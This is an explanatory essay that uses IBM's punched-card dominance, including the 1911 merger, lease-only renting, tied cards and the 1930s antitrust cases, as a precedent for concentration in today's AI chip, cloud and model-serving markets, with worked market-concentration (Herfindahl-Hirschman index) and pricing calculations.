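# IBM's Punched-Card Dominance as a Precedent for Concentration in AI Computing and Cloud Services

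## What is being compared, and when does a past case predict?

International Business Machines (IBM) was the leading American maker of punched-card machines, which businesses and governments used to process records before electronic computers replaced them. The company was formed by a merger in 1911, took its present name in 1924, and by the mid-1930s owned more than four-fifths of the punched-card tabulating machines in use in the United States. In 1932 and again in later decades, the US government sued IBM under the antitrust laws, which protect competition between firms.

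A few companies now supply much of the computing capacity that artificial intelligence runs on, and IBM is an obvious precedent for them. IBM also supplied large organisations with a way of processing information that they could hardly do without, on terms that made it difficult to leave. It is less clear whether its history predicts anything about AI, because that depends on how similar the two markets are and how much can be learned from one past case.

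### Punched-card data processing

A punched card held one record, such as one person in a census or one sale in a shop, as a pattern of holes. The machines that punched, sorted and tabulated the cards are called unit record equipment. Herman Hollerith, a former Census Bureau employee, supplied them for the 1890 US census after winning a contest in which three entrants processed a sample of the 1880 returns. According to the Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine*, Hollerith took 72.5 hours to record the data, while the other two took 100.5 and 144.5 hours. He then took 5.5 hours to prepare it for tabulation, while they took 44.5 and 55.5.

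In the census, a clerk punched about 500 cards a day. Another clerk laid each card in a press and closed a lid of spring-loaded pins over it. A pin passed through each hole into a small cup of mercury and completed an electric circuit, which moved one of 40 dials forward by one. The clerk then dropped the card into a compartment of a sorting box. The Census Bureau puts an experienced clerk's speed at 80 cards a minute, while IBM's *Origin, History and Development of Calculating Machines* calls 50 or 60 a good average. The Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census* gives 7,000 cards a day for an average operator, or about 15 a minute over an eight-hour day, which is still at least ten times faster than working by hand.

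These first machines could only count. Hollerith's later models could also add, which made them usable for accounting, according to Columbia University's *Hollerith 1890 Census Tabulator and the evolution of the IBM punch card*. Early commercial users included insurers that analysed risks, railroads that analysed freight, a department store and a steel company, according to an undated introductory manual from IBM. In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp*, Judge Woolsey (1935) recorded 3,303 users of IBM's machines besides the federal government, a figure both sides accepted.

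A payroll shows how the machines of that period worked together. In an invented example, a factory has 400 workers, each with a three-digit employee number and one time card a day, so a five-day week produces 2,000 cards. An IBM manual for one of its accounting machines, as the company later called tabulating machines, divides such a job into three steps (IBM, 1944).

1. At the punch, a clerk reads each time card and keys in the employee number, the department and the hours. The machine cuts a hole for each digit in the column reserved for it. Some payroll offices saved themselves the copying: Worthington (2007), in *1401 Restoration Tour*, describes time cards that carried the punched hours themselves.

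2. The sorter puts the cards in order of employee number, one column at a time. A wire brush rests on the moving card, and where there is a hole it touches a metal roller underneath. The resulting electrical pulse opens a path to the pocket for that digit. A three-digit number takes three runs. At 400 cards a minute, the top speed in the 1935 court record, the deck needs 15 minutes of running time.

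3. The tabulating machine reads every column of a card at once and adds the hours to a counter. It also compares the employee number on each card with the number on the card behind. When the two differ, it prints the worker's total, clears the counter and carries on. The operator arranges all this beforehand by plugging wires into a control panel. At 150 cards a minute the run takes about 13 minutes, and a clerk or a separate multiplying machine then turns hours into pay.

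The factory can use the same deck again. If the operator sorts it by department, the tabulating machine will print each department's labour cost. *Inside card sorters* (2016) gives a similar example, in which a shop could get its sales by department. According to IBM's introductory manual, the basic principle of the method is that a clerk records a fact once and the machines use it many times.

It also meant that a customer's files built up in a form that suited one maker's machines. By 1935 IBM had only one rival in the United States, Remington Rand. Nearly three-quarters of the cards IBM sold had 80 columns of rectangular holes, which its machines read electrically. Remington's cards had 45 or 90 columns of round holes, and its machines detected them with metal pins.

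### The three layers of AI computing

The market for AI computing has three layers. The lowest consists of AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Above them are cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which install thousands of accelerators in data centres and rent them out over a network, by the hour or under multi-year contracts. The top layer is model serving, which means running a trained model to answer customers' requests. OpenAI and Anthropic serve their own models, and other firms serve models that developers have published for anyone to run. Firms usually charge per million tokens, a token being a short piece of text, often part of a word.

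Suppose an insurer wants a summary of a letter about a claim. Its software sends the text to a model-serving company, which passes it to a server rented from a cloud provider. The server's accelerators hold the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and compute the summary one token at a time. The insurer receives the summary within seconds. It pays the serving company for the tokens, and the serving company pays the cloud provider for the server. The cloud provider has already paid the chip maker for the accelerators.

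One company can work in more than one layer. Google, for example, designs accelerators, rents them out and serves its own Gemini models. But IBM alone did work that is now split across layers. It built its machines, rented them directly to the organisations that used them and sold the cards, while customers' own staff ran the jobs. Nvidia mostly sells its chips, and cloud providers do most of the renting. Anyone comparing AI with IBM therefore has to specify the layer.

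### Concentration, market power and remedies

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or capacity. Market power is a firm's ability to raise its prices or worsen its terms without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. The two often occur together, but a firm with 30 per cent of sales and customers who cannot leave may have much more power than a firm with 90 per cent whose customers can move to a newcomer next month. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, therefore treats concentration as an indicator of potential harm. Showing that a firm has market power also requires evidence on prices, entry by new firms and what happens when customers try to leave.

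The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one firm has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and a market with a great many small firms has one close to zero. If four cloud providers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of sales, their HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, it rises to 3,400. The increase is twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. A merger of firms that do not compete therefore adds nothing, so the merger of 1911 did not raise the HHI for tabulating machines, since only one of the four firms made them.

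Under the merger guidelines that the US agencies issued in 2023, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A market divided equally among five firms has an HHI of 2,000, so it meets that definition. The 2010 guidelines had set the threshold for presuming a merger unlawful at 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), so the presumption can now apply in many more markets. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines would remain the framework for merger review, and Justus, Dunlop and colleagues write in *Merger Control 2026* (2026) that they continue to shape enforcement.

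According to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger may harm competition if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, though the merging firms can try to rebut that presumption. A company that grows large without buying a competitor does not trigger it, however high the HHI climbs.

All these figures depend on how the market is defined. The agreed facts in Woolsey describe adding machines, cash registers and calculators from Burroughs, National Cash Register and others, which did some of the same work. None of them could read a punched card, or sort and total recorded data without further keying. If those machines are excluded, IBM and Remington shared the whole market, and its HHI, calculated from tabulating machines in use, was about 7,550. Including them would have made the HHI far lower. It is similarly difficult to decide whether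 to count accelerators that a cloud provider designs for its own data centres and never sells.

A leading firm may keep its customers through tying or switching costs. Tying means supplying one product only if the customer also takes another from the same seller. IBM's standard lease in the early 1930s, for example, allowed customers to use only IBM's cards in its machines. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids such a lease condition where its effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially or tend to create a monopoly, in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1936). Switching cost is what a customer must spend or give up to change supplier. A company leaving IBM for Remington would have had to transfer any records it still needed to cards of a different format and retrain its staff.

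Courts and regulators have two broad kinds of remedy. A conduct remedy changes how a firm behaves. Justice Stone (1936) reviewed one in *International Business Machines Corporation v. United States*, an order that forbade IBM to lease machines on condition that customers use only its cards. Orders to license patents to all who ask (compulsory licensing), or to price separately what a firm had sold as a package (unbundling), are also conduct remedies. A structural remedy changes what a firm owns. Open Oregon's *Corporate Mergers* gives the common example of a merger that regulators allow only if the firm sells some of its parts, and the law sometimes permits them to break up a large firm. Either kind can appear in a consent decree, a court order that settles a case on terms both sides accept. Conduct remedies are usually easier to obtain, but someone then has to check for years that the firm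 complies.

### Four tests of a precedent

People remember IBM because it won, which limits what we can learn from its history about how often such firms win. Suppose that in 20 markets the leading maker leased its machines and required customers to buy its supplies. Someone looking for a famous monopoly would find one whether 5 or 19 of those makers had become dominant, so finding one doesn't help us tell which number is right.

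A single case is much better evidence of how dominance comes about. Leases, prices and court records let a historian trace and check each step. For instance, Woolsey records that some federal agencies could use other makers' cards in IBM's machines but paid about 15 per cent more rent for doing so. This is direct evidence that the card condition was worth money to IBM, even if many other firms tried the same thing and failed. Four tests help decide how far such evidence applies to AI.

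Using IBM as a precedent requires checking whether the mechanism that produced its dominance is also present in AI computing and cloud services. Similar market shares are not enough, because firms reach them by different routes. According to the agreed facts of 1935, people commonly recognised IBM's machines as superior in many ways to others that could do some of the same work. If quality explains most of IBM's share, a modern firm with similar contracts but a poorer product should not expect IBM's results.

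*Are the conditions that the mechanism needed present today?* IBM's requirement that customers use its cards depended on several conditions. IBM owned the machines and could immediately take them back from a customer who broke the terms. The cards had to meet very fine tolerances and had no other use. The only rival firm also leased its machines. A chip maker that sells its products outright cannot repossess them, so it would need some other way to enforce a similar requirement.

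The effect of a remedy can be hard to separate from that of new technology. Electronic computers began to replace punched-card machines in the 1950s, the same decade in which IBM accepted a consent decree, so either could have caused a later fall in IBM's share. Timing helps separate the two effects if the change begins before the new technology has spread. Comparing the product that the decree covered with similar products that it did not cover also helps.

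*Do comparable cases turn out the same way?* Shoe machinery closely resembles the IBM case. The U.S. government's *Brief for the United States* (1914) summarises a case in which non-competing firms, each making 60 to 80 per cent of its kind of machine, combined. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Company* (1918), the government attacked both the merger and the resulting company's leases, and the defendants replied that they had only joined businesses that were not rivals. But people remember shoe machinery because one firm dominated, so a fair comparison would include makers that leased and tied in the same way and lost their lead.

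IBM's later success in computers is a poor candidate for a second, independent case. *Chromium Plated Tabulator*, a study of how businesses moved from punched cards to computers, cites work by the historians Martin Campbell-Kelly, JoAnne Yates and William Aspray, who found that the computer industry was largely a continuation of the office-machine industry before it. On their account, events in the 1930s contributed as much to IBM's dominance in computers as events in the 1960s did.

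## Did the 1911 merger make IBM dominant?

Herman Hollerith's company already had a monopoly on tabulating machines in the United States when it joined the merger of 1911. Ruggles and Magnuson, in *Census Technology, Politics, and Institutional Change, 1790-2020*, describe its earlier position as a complete monopoly. Yates (1993), in *Co-evolution of Information Processing Technology and Use*, a study of tabulating machines in life insurance, found that it was still the only commercial supplier in 1910. The merger cannot have created the monopoly. It may still have helped the company hold off a rival that started up in 1911, but that is harder to judge.

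### The four firms

Of the four companies, only Hollerith's Tabulating Machine Company made tabulating machines. International Time Recording made clocks that recorded when employees arrived and left. IBM's *The International Time Recording Company* describes one type, which printed the employee's number and the time on a paper tape when the employee inserted a special key. On another, the employee swung a pointer round a large ring to the right number and pressed it in. The Computing Scale Company of America made shop scales with a chart that showed what goods cost at a given weight and price per pound, as Sobel explains in *IBM Changes Its Name and Product Line* (2023).

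The fourth firm, Bundy Manufacturing, was the first in the United States to make and sell time clocks successfully, according to the company history *Bundy Manufacturing Company*. Its clock business passed to International Time Recording between 1900 and 1902, and Bundy then made adding machines. Some accounts, including IBM's own, count only three firms, probably because Bundy no longer made time clocks, its factory stood next to International Time Recording's in Endicott, New York, and the new company's name, Computing-Tabulating-Recording (CTR), covered only the other three. But the 1911 prospectus for CTR's shares included Bundy, and the Library of Congress' *Trusts, Combinations, and Charles R. Flint* (2024) also lists four firms.

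The 1911 merger removed no competitor from the tabulating market. Bundy's adding machines came closest to competing with tabulators, but they could not read punched cards. CTR was a holding company that owned the firms' shares while they operated under their own names, and it did not fully integrate them until 1933.

### Why Flint combined them

Charles Flint, the New York financier who arranged the merger, had made his name by combining competitors. The Library of Congress lists several of his earlier deals. United States Rubber combined at least nine makers of rubber shoes and boots in 1892. In 1899, American Woolen combined a number of mills, and American Chicle combined half a dozen chewing-gum companies.

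CTR was a different kind of deal, which Flint called an "allied consolidation". He explained in his 1923 autobiography that in normal times any one of the three lines of business could earn enough to pay the interest on the company's bonds and set money aside to repay them. In bad times, the company would have "three chances instead of one" of meeting its obligations. IBM says instead that Flint combined clocks, scales and tabulators because he saw in them a common emphasis on data. That account dates from long after data had become IBM's whole business, and Flint's own explanation fits the finances of 1911 better.

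CTR began with $6.5 million of bonded debt, about three times its current assets. The Guaranty Trust Company, a New York bank, lent $4 million of it. Sobel puts the starting loan at $7 million over thirty years at 6 per cent, a high rate at the time. In the year to April 1911, the four merging firms together earned about $950,000 net.

At 6 per cent, the interest on $6.5 million comes to $390,000 a year, so the combined earnings covered it about 2.4 times. Flint claimed that each of the three lines could have paid the interest alone. That would have required combined earnings of at least three times the interest, or $1.17 million, before setting anything aside for repayment. The previous year's earnings were too low for the claim to be true of all three.

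According to Sobel, Flint saw International Time Recording, rather than Hollerith's tabulating company, as the most promising part of CTR, and the time-recording executives dominated the first board. Flint is usually said to have paid $2.3 million for Hollerith's company, of which Hollerith received $1.2 million. Hollerith became chief engineer and had no say in choosing officers. These arrangements suggest that Flint was not planning to dominate data processing.

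### The clock makers did combine with rivals

International Time Recording had itself grown by merging with and buying competitors. It started in 1900 as a selling agency for three makers of time recorders and time stamps, according to the outline history *International Time Recording Company*. It acquired a fourth maker, Chicago Time Register, in 1901, and all four merged into it in 1902. It then bought two makers of dial recorders, Dey in 1907 and Syracuse in 1908. These purchases would have raised the HHI for time clocks.

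IBM's later position did not come from clocks, the business where buying rivals should have mattered most. Sobel writes that sales of clocks and scales stagnated while tabulating grew. By 1958, when IBM sold its clock division, the division brought in less than 3 per cent of the company's revenue. These figures describe sales, not market share, so IBM may have kept a strong position in clocks. But a strong position in what was by then a small market cannot account for IBM's place in data processing.

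### How the Census Bureau created a rival

Hollerith's dispute with his largest customer changed competition in tabulating machines far more than the merger did. For the 1890 census, the government rented 56 machines for four years and paid $230,390, about 40 per cent of what it expected to save in wages. For the 1900 census, Hollerith won a second contest, against the Massachusetts statistician Charles Pidgin. According to Ruggles and Magnuson, Hollerith supplied 311 tabulating machines, 20 automatic sorters and 1,021 punches for $428,239 in rent. The Franklin Institute's *Case Files* calls the rent noticeably high and attributes it to the company's dominance.

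Until 1902 the census office closed after each census, so it had little reason to own machines. After Congress made it permanent, its new director, Simon North, wanted equipment under the Bureau's own control. North also thought Hollerith's rents were exorbitant, and Hollerith had lobbied against his appointment partly for that reason. Hollerith would not lower the rents, and the Bureau removed his machines and briefly used Pidgin's, which were slower.

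Hollerith's original patents were due to expire in January 1906. In 1905 North obtained $40,000 from Congress to develop tabulating machinery, less than a tenth of the rent for the 1900 census, and in 1907 he used the money to set up a machine shop. The shop hired James Powers, an immigrant from Russia who had invented machinery for several firms, and four discontented engineers from Hollerith's company. To attract them, the Bureau let its engineers patent their own inventions, provided the government could use them for free.

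Hollerith believed the shop was infringing his patents. He lobbied the Secretary of Commerce and President Roosevelt, but Roosevelt was unsympathetic. After William Howard Taft became president in 1909, Hollerith got North dismissed, but the next director, Edward Durand, kept to North's plan. Less than three months before the 1910 count was due to begin, Hollerith sued over card-sorting machines that the shop was altering. He won a restraining order, but a District of Columbia court overturned it, and the case came to nothing.

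Powers's new punches jammed so often that clerks did the early punching on old Hollerith punches the Bureau owned. The shop reduced the jamming, and clerks eventually punched about two-thirds of the cards on the Powers machines. They did most of the tabulating on machines the shop had designed.

In 1911 Powers left the Bureau and founded the Powers Tabulating Machine Company, with a full line of punches, sorters and tabulating machines. Lars Heide, a historian of punched-card systems quoted in Whiki's *Heide 2009*, also says that Hollerith's company faced its first American challengers in the 1910s. So the market became less concentrated just as the merger took place. In 1927 Powers's company became part of Remington Rand, the one rival that IBM still faced in 1935.

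The Bureau could replace Hollerith because it was large, his patents were expiring, and it could hire away engineers. The patent rule allowed Powers to take his inventions to other customers. Without that rule, only the government might have used the new machines.

Large insurers also sponsored alternatives to Hollerith's machines, with less effect on the American market. In 1895 John Gore, an actuary at the Prudential in the United States, installed a sorter he had designed that handled 250 cards a minute, much faster than Hollerith's sorting box. Yates found no sign that he considered selling it to other insurers. Metropolitan Life, the largest American insurer, hired the inventor J. Royden Peirce to build machines to its own requirements, but refused his proposal to share the costs and results with other users. By 1926 it had paid him more than $1 million, and an internal study found that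 he had never delivered a complete installation to anyone. Powers, by contrast, rented standard machines to any customer, and the same difference matters for cloud companies that design their own chips.

### What the merger contributed

Powers's tabulating machine could print totals, whereas operators of Hollerith's had to copy them from dials. In 1914 Gershom Smith, general manager of CTR's tabulating subsidiary, warned that Peirce's machine threatened the subsidiary's business with life insurers and that Powers's threatened its business with other insurers. Yates reports that insurers paid the subsidiary almost $140,000 a year in rent and card purchases, nearly 15 per cent of its 1913 revenue of about $950,000. Two insurers, Travelers and Phoenix, soon took Powers machines. They could switch easily because they rented their equipment and Powers's machines used compatible cards.

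CTR had no printing tabulator until about 1920, so for several years the merger did not stop customers from leaving. CTR's new machine was more reliable than Powers's and printed totals automatically, while Powers's needed an extra card wherever a total was due. By 1924 both insurers had returned to CTR because its machine was better. The merger contributed to their return only if it helped CTR develop or sell that machine.

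The best case for the merger is that it brought in Thomas Watson. Before 1911 Hollerith's company was a small firm run by an inventor, with weak manufacturing and management, and its 1907 backlog of orders took until 1909 to clear. CTR's early management did not impress Flint either, and in May 1914 he hired Watson as general manager. Watson had been a star salesman at National Cash Register (NCR), which had fired him. He had also been criminally convicted in 1913 for his part in a scheme to drive NCR's competitors out of business. In 1915 an appeals court ordered a new trial, which never took place, and CTR then made Watson its president.

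Watson decided that tabulating had the best prospects and also became president of that subsidiary. After recognising the threat from Powers and Peirce, he set up a development department, which helped CTR respond to them. IBM says that he concentrated resources on tabulating and that revenue doubled within four years. Revenue rose from $4.2 million in 1914 to a peak of $16 million in 1920, although American prices also roughly doubled over that period.

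However, an investor who had bought Hollerith's company without the clock and scale businesses could also have hired Watson. A firm with less than $1 million in revenue might have found his $25,000 salary harder to justify, but it would have had the same reasons to hire him.

The merger may also have helped by giving the tabulating business access to cash from the clock business. Time recording was at first CTR's main source of revenue, and the tabulating subsidiary's revenue in 1913 was less than a quarter of CTR's total revenue in 1914. It is uncertain whether clock profits paid for the new tabulating machines. Tabulating also had its own income, which Sobel describes as a steady cash flow from leases and large profits from cards. By 1918 CTR was making 30 million cards a month for the Midwest alone. It is also unclear when tabulating became CTR's largest line. Yates calls it the central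 part of CTR within a few years of the merger, and it was certainly the largest by the early 1930s.

Credit mattered most in 1921, when CTR's sales fell to $10.6 million and it ran short of cash. Guaranty Trust lent it money again, while Watson laid off staff and cut spending on research and development. A small independent tabulating company might not have found such a lender. Events in Britain suggest that financial backing was important. The British Prudential, an insurer unrelated to the American one, bought the local Powers agency in 1919 and funded it well. Yates writes that the agency competed on much more even terms than the financially weak Powers company did in the United States.

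But the merger was also part of the reason CTR needed credit. By IBM's account, CTR stalled within a few years, with heavy debt and managers who resented the merger and resisted integration. An independent Hollerith company would not have had to make payments on the bonds Flint used to launch CTR.

Remington Rand also combined a tabulating business with firms in other lines, in its case typewriters and office supplies, but by the mid-1930s it had less than a fifth of the tabulating machines in use. The comparison is rough because Remington Rand's merger came 16 years after CTR's. Still, both tabulating businesses were part of such mergers and only IBM's became dominant, so the merger alone is a weak explanation.

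### The purchase of Peirce's patents

In 1922 CTR bought Peirce's main engineering shop and the rights to his patents, and hired him. This came closer to combining rivals than anything in the 1911 merger did. Peirce had installed a system at the life insurer Mutual Benefit and had contracts with Metropolitan Life and the American Prudential. In 1918 a vice president of Metropolitan Life had predicted that Peirce's machines would eventually replace both Hollerith's and Powers's.

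CTR gained little market share by acquiring Peirce's business, since he built each system to order and usually delivered late. Yates concludes that Peirce was never a serious challenger because he lacked the business ability to develop his inventions. His patents were more valuable to CTR than his customers. Some covered machines that could print letters as well as digits, which insurers wanted for lists of policyholders. The British Powers agency had developed such a machine by 1920, and CTR needed one to compete.

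IBM took nine years to respond, introducing its own alphabetical tabulator only in 1931, partly because Peirce's system was incompatible with Hollerith's and partly because Peirce kept working for Metropolitan Life. According to IBM, Watson asked Peirce and another inventor, Lake, for separate designs for a card that could hold more data. Lake proposed the smaller rectangular holes used in IBM's 80-column card. The purchase kept Peirce's patents away from Powers, but Powers's company remained a competitor, first on its own and then as part of Remington Rand.

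## How did IBM keep more than four-fifths of the punched-card machines?

In 1935 IBM owned 4,303 tabulating machines in use in the United States, or 85.7 per cent of the total. According to the agreed facts in Woolsey, it also owned 4,106 sorters (86.1 per cent) and 8,412 punches (81.6 per cent), and it made 81 per cent of all tabulating cards, about three billion a year. Remington Rand owned substantially all the other machines. If it owned every one of them, the HHI for tabulating machines was:

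85.7² + 14.3² = 7,344.5 + 204.5 = 7,549

That is more than four times the current US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The same calculation gives about 7,600 for sorters and 7,000 for punches.

Most of IBM's customers were small. Outside the federal government, 3,303 users had at most 4,303 tabulating machines among them, so at least seven in ten users had no more than one. A customer that small could not set up its own machine shop, as the Census Bureau had done, so it had to deal with one of two suppliers.

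IBM and Remington both leased their machines and required customers to buy their cards as well. These shared practices may explain why no third firm broke into the market, but they cannot by themselves explain why IBM had six tabulating machines in use for every one of Remington's.

### Renting and never selling

IBM had sold no tabulating machines for thirty years, and the only punches it sold were hand-operated. Its customers received a licence to use a machine at a stated place for stated work, and they could not transfer that licence.

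Suppose a sorter rents for $55 a month, the rate the Computer History Museum gives for IBM's later Type 82. The other figures are invented. The sorter lasts ten years, and a maker willing to sell it would charge $3,000. A mail-order firm buys one, uses it for five years and sells it to a small shop for $1,000. Over the remaining five years, that works out to $200 a year for the shop, plus repairs, compared with $660 a year to rent from the maker. Each sorter the maker sells to a large firm becomes a cheap alternative to the maker's own machines within a few years.

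If the maker only rents, the mail-order firm pays $55 in the first month instead of $3,000, and it can return the sorter when the lease ends. That helps a customer who is short of cash or unsure whether the machine will be useful. But the used sorter goes back to the maker, which is the only place the shop can get one. The maker can scrap it or rent it to the shop at whatever price it chooses.

Waldman (1997), in *Eliminating the Market for Secondhand Goods*, argued that IBM, United Shoe Machinery and Xerox adopted lease-only policies partly to eliminate the second-hand market for their machines. Economists had previously thought that a monopolist had no reason to do this, because buyers pay more for a machine they can resell, so the maker collects the resale value in the original price. Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, replied that this reasoning treats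 several old machines as a perfect substitute for a new one. If old machines are simply worse, the customers who value quality most will pay more for a new one when they can't buy a cheap used one instead. A maker could also sell its machines and buy them back later, but once customers have paid, it has little reason to spend money on removing old machines.

Ronald Coase gave a different reason for leasing. A firm that sells durable machines is tempted to cut its price later to reach customers who refused the first price, and buyers who expect this will wait. A firm that rents its machines would reduce its own continuing income by cutting the price, so customers have less reason to wait. Waldman rejects this explanation for United Shoe because it requires short leases and United's ran for 17 years. Under IBM's federal lease, a customer who broke the terms owed rent for the rest of "the first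 year, or contract period", which suggests that IBM's leases were much shorter. Coase's explanation therefore fits IBM better than it fits United Shoe.

Some economists think leasing was just an efficient way to supply complicated machines. IBM's rent included maintenance, according to the Computer History Museum, so IBM both built the machines and paid to repair them. But the museum also says that other makers thought offering machines for sale might give them a competitive advantage, which implies that some customers wanted to own their machines.

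A lease-only maker also has a reason to delay better models. Suppose a faster sorter would rent for $70 a month and cost $840 to build. A new rival would recover the cost in 12 months. The established maker would gain only $15 a month when a customer traded in the old model, so it would need 56 months unless it could rent the returned machine to someone else. Yates, citing the historian Martin Campbell-Kelly, describes the same pressure on makers of tabulating machines. This pressure may help explain why Powers's company had printing and alphabetical tabulators before IBM did.

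Leasing did not lock customers in for long, either. They could leave when the lease ended, as Travelers and Phoenix did, without losing money as they would by abandoning a machine they had bought.

The maker also carries the risk that demand will fall. Jordan (1956), in *A Survey of Punched Card Development*, describes a surplus of used machines after the First World War that were as good as anything CTR could then build. Because CTR rented out its machines, it presumably owned most of the surplus. Jordan thinks the surplus hurt the company more than the Depression did and pushed it to develop better models.

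IBM's rental income from machines seems to have held up during the Depression. Its receipts from cards fell by 30 per cent between 1930 and 1932, but its profit before depreciation, interest and taxes fell only from $10.97 million in 1930 to $10.07 million in 1933. Remington Rand's profit went from $9.72 million to a loss over the same three years. The losses may have come mainly from its other products, but they left it less able to invest in tabulating machines.

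### Tied cards and the 15 per cent surcharge

A commercial customer who broke IBM's card condition lost the machine and still owed the rent for the rest of the term. With five months left at $300 a month, the customer would owe $1,500.

It is not obvious why IBM needed this condition. Customers care about the total cost of their work, so if cards cost more, they will pay less for the machine. A firm that controls the machines could therefore leave cards to others and charge a higher rent for the machines.

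One answer is that card purchases measure how much a customer uses the machine. Suppose two offices rent the same machine for $100 a month, and one buys 10,000 cards a month while the other buys 200,000. If the maker earns 50 cents on every thousand cards, it gets an extra $5 from the first office and $100 from the second. The maker collects more from the customer who probably values the machine more, without having to find out who that is. IBM's price in 1934 was a little over a dollar per thousand cards, judging by its receipts. Card purchases measured use imperfectly, because customers ran the same card through the machines many times. The Department of Justice's *Section 2 Report* (2008) discusses this kind of price discrimination separately from the harm tying may do to competition, but one tie can have both effects.

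Tying can also protect the main product. Waldman describes a model, developed with the economist Dennis Carlton, in which a rival first sells something used with the monopolist's product and later enters the monopolist's own market. A tie removes the early sales that would have made entry worthwhile. A company selling cards to IBM's customers might likewise have gone on to build machines. The agreed facts do not show that anyone was planning to, so this is only a possible effect of the tie.

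In August 1927 George Carter, who ran the government's printing office, asked the FTC to act against the tie. The FTC held a hearing at which only IBM, its tabulating subsidiary and Remington Rand appeared, and decided not to issue a complaint.

Federal agencies could avoid the requirement to use IBM's cards by paying a 15 per cent surcharge on their rent. The surcharge began on the day an agency first punched a government-made card and stopped if the agency went back to IBM's cards. It covered every machine in the agreement, so an agency that used a few government cards paid as much extra rent as one that used only government cards.

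Stone used IBM's accounts to work out when making cards was worthwhile for the government. Over ten years IBM's receipts averaged $9,710,389 a year from machines and $3,192,700 from cards. If every customer had paid the surcharge, it would have come to:

0.15 × $9,710,389 = $1,456,558

$1,456,558 ÷ $3,192,700 = 0.456

An average customer who paid $1,000 in rent bought $329 worth of cards. The surcharge on that rent was $150, or about 46 per cent of what the customer spent on cards. That left $179 to make the same cards, about 54 per cent of IBM's price. Stone's figure was "less than 55 percent".

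The government chose to pay, and used large quantities of its own cards every day. If it did so to save money, it was making cards for little more than half of IBM's price. IBM made billions of cards on specialised machinery, so it presumably spent no more per card. On that reasoning, at least 45 per cent of IBM's card price remained after production costs.

But this calculation cannot prove what IBM earned on cards. It uses averages, and an agency that bought twice as many cards for each dollar of rent would have faced a surcharge of only 23 per cent of its card spending. That agency would have saved money by making its own cards if they cost less than 77 per cent of IBM's price. The government may also have left overheads out of its costs, or printed its own cards for reasons other than cost. IBM's price also included the design of each customer's card.

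IBM's profit on cards was "substantial", according to the agreed facts, which give no figure. Later figures suggest the same, as IBM puts cards at roughly 20 per cent of its revenue and 30 per cent of its profit in the mid-1950s.

### Did the machines need IBM's cards?

IBM argued in its defence that poor cards would damage its machines' reputation. Because the machines sensed holes electrically, a speck of carbon in the paper could act as an extra hole and send the card to the wrong pocket. Cards also had to be the right thickness. In the tabulating machine, a metal plate with a ridge five thousandths of an inch high pushed cards off the bottom of the stack 150 times a minute. If a card was too thin, two could go through together and jam the machine, and a card that was too thick could crumple.

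IBM ran all its card paper over fine electrical brushes to find and cut out the faulty parts. Its lawyers argued that a bad card might cause an error that went unnoticed for a long time, and that customers would then blame the machine.

IBM had agreed, in the facts submitted for trial, that others could make satisfactory cards, though nobody disputed that the cards had to be precise. The card paper involved no patent or secret process, IBM's suppliers were free to sell it to anyone, and the government's cards worked in IBM's machines. Remington's cards also worked mechanically in IBM's older 45-column machines. Remington did not test them for carbon specks, which Stone attributed to the agreement that kept it from selling cards for those machines.

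The danger of hidden errors is the best part of IBM's case, since a customer may not be able to tell a faulty card from a faulty machine. Stone answered that IBM could warn customers about unsuitable cards or require in its leases that any card meet a specification. Either would have protected the machines while allowing other firms to sell cards. The surcharge also weakens IBM's defence, because IBM accepted outside cards from the government for a fixed percentage of the rent, whether or not those cards caused any trouble.

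Woolsey thought it would be better for IBM's salesmen to make the argument to customers than for its lawyers to make it in court. If outside cards did cause trouble, he expected customers to return to IBM's cards on their own.

### Patents and the new card

IBM also claimed that its patents gave it control over the cards. Woolsey declined to consider the patents and noted that no court had ruled on their validity. Stone observed that they seemed to cover only cards that were already punched, while customers bought blank cards and punched them themselves. He based his decision on the Clayton Act, which applies to leased machines "whether patented or unpatented".

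IBM's patents helped it more in the market than in court. Its cards and Remington's were compatible until 1928, when IBM introduced the 80-column card. Patents covered the new card's rectangular holes, and the mechanical pins in Remington's machines could not read the card anyway. Yates concludes that the new card ended easy switching between the two firms and made it harder for Remington to win customers from IBM.

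IBM could modify its machines to take both its new cards and the old 45-column ones, so customers could switch without throwing away their files. Remington had to respond with its own new card, which fitted 90 shorter columns in two rows. By IBM's own account, one business advantage of the rectangular design was that it would work only in IBM's machines. But the card was also better, because it held far more data, and insurers needed the space for names.

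This tied a customer to IBM more tightly the longer its cards stayed in use. A hypothetical insurer with 500,000 policies, each on one card, would need 625 working days of clerks' time to move its file to another format, if one clerk punched 1,600 cards a day and a second keyed them again at the same rate to check them. A life insurance policy can run for fifty years, so the insurer could not wait for the old cards to become useless. A shop that punched its sales each month and discarded the cards after the monthly report could change supplier at the end of any month.

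Other patents protected IBM for a shorter time. Yates notes that CTR had patented automatic control, the device that let its machine calculate totals automatically, and that Metropolitan Life preferred CTR's machines for some of its work because of this device. But Jordan lists automatic control among the equipment that Remington offered by January 1930.

### The agreement with Remington Rand

On 4 March 1931 IBM's tabulating subsidiary and Remington Rand agreed not to seek card orders from each other's customers in the United States or Canada, except from those who used both companies' machines. Each promised to promote its own cards to the users of its own machines, and not to encourage them to buy anyone else's. According to Stone, each also agreed to use leases that tied its cards to its machines.

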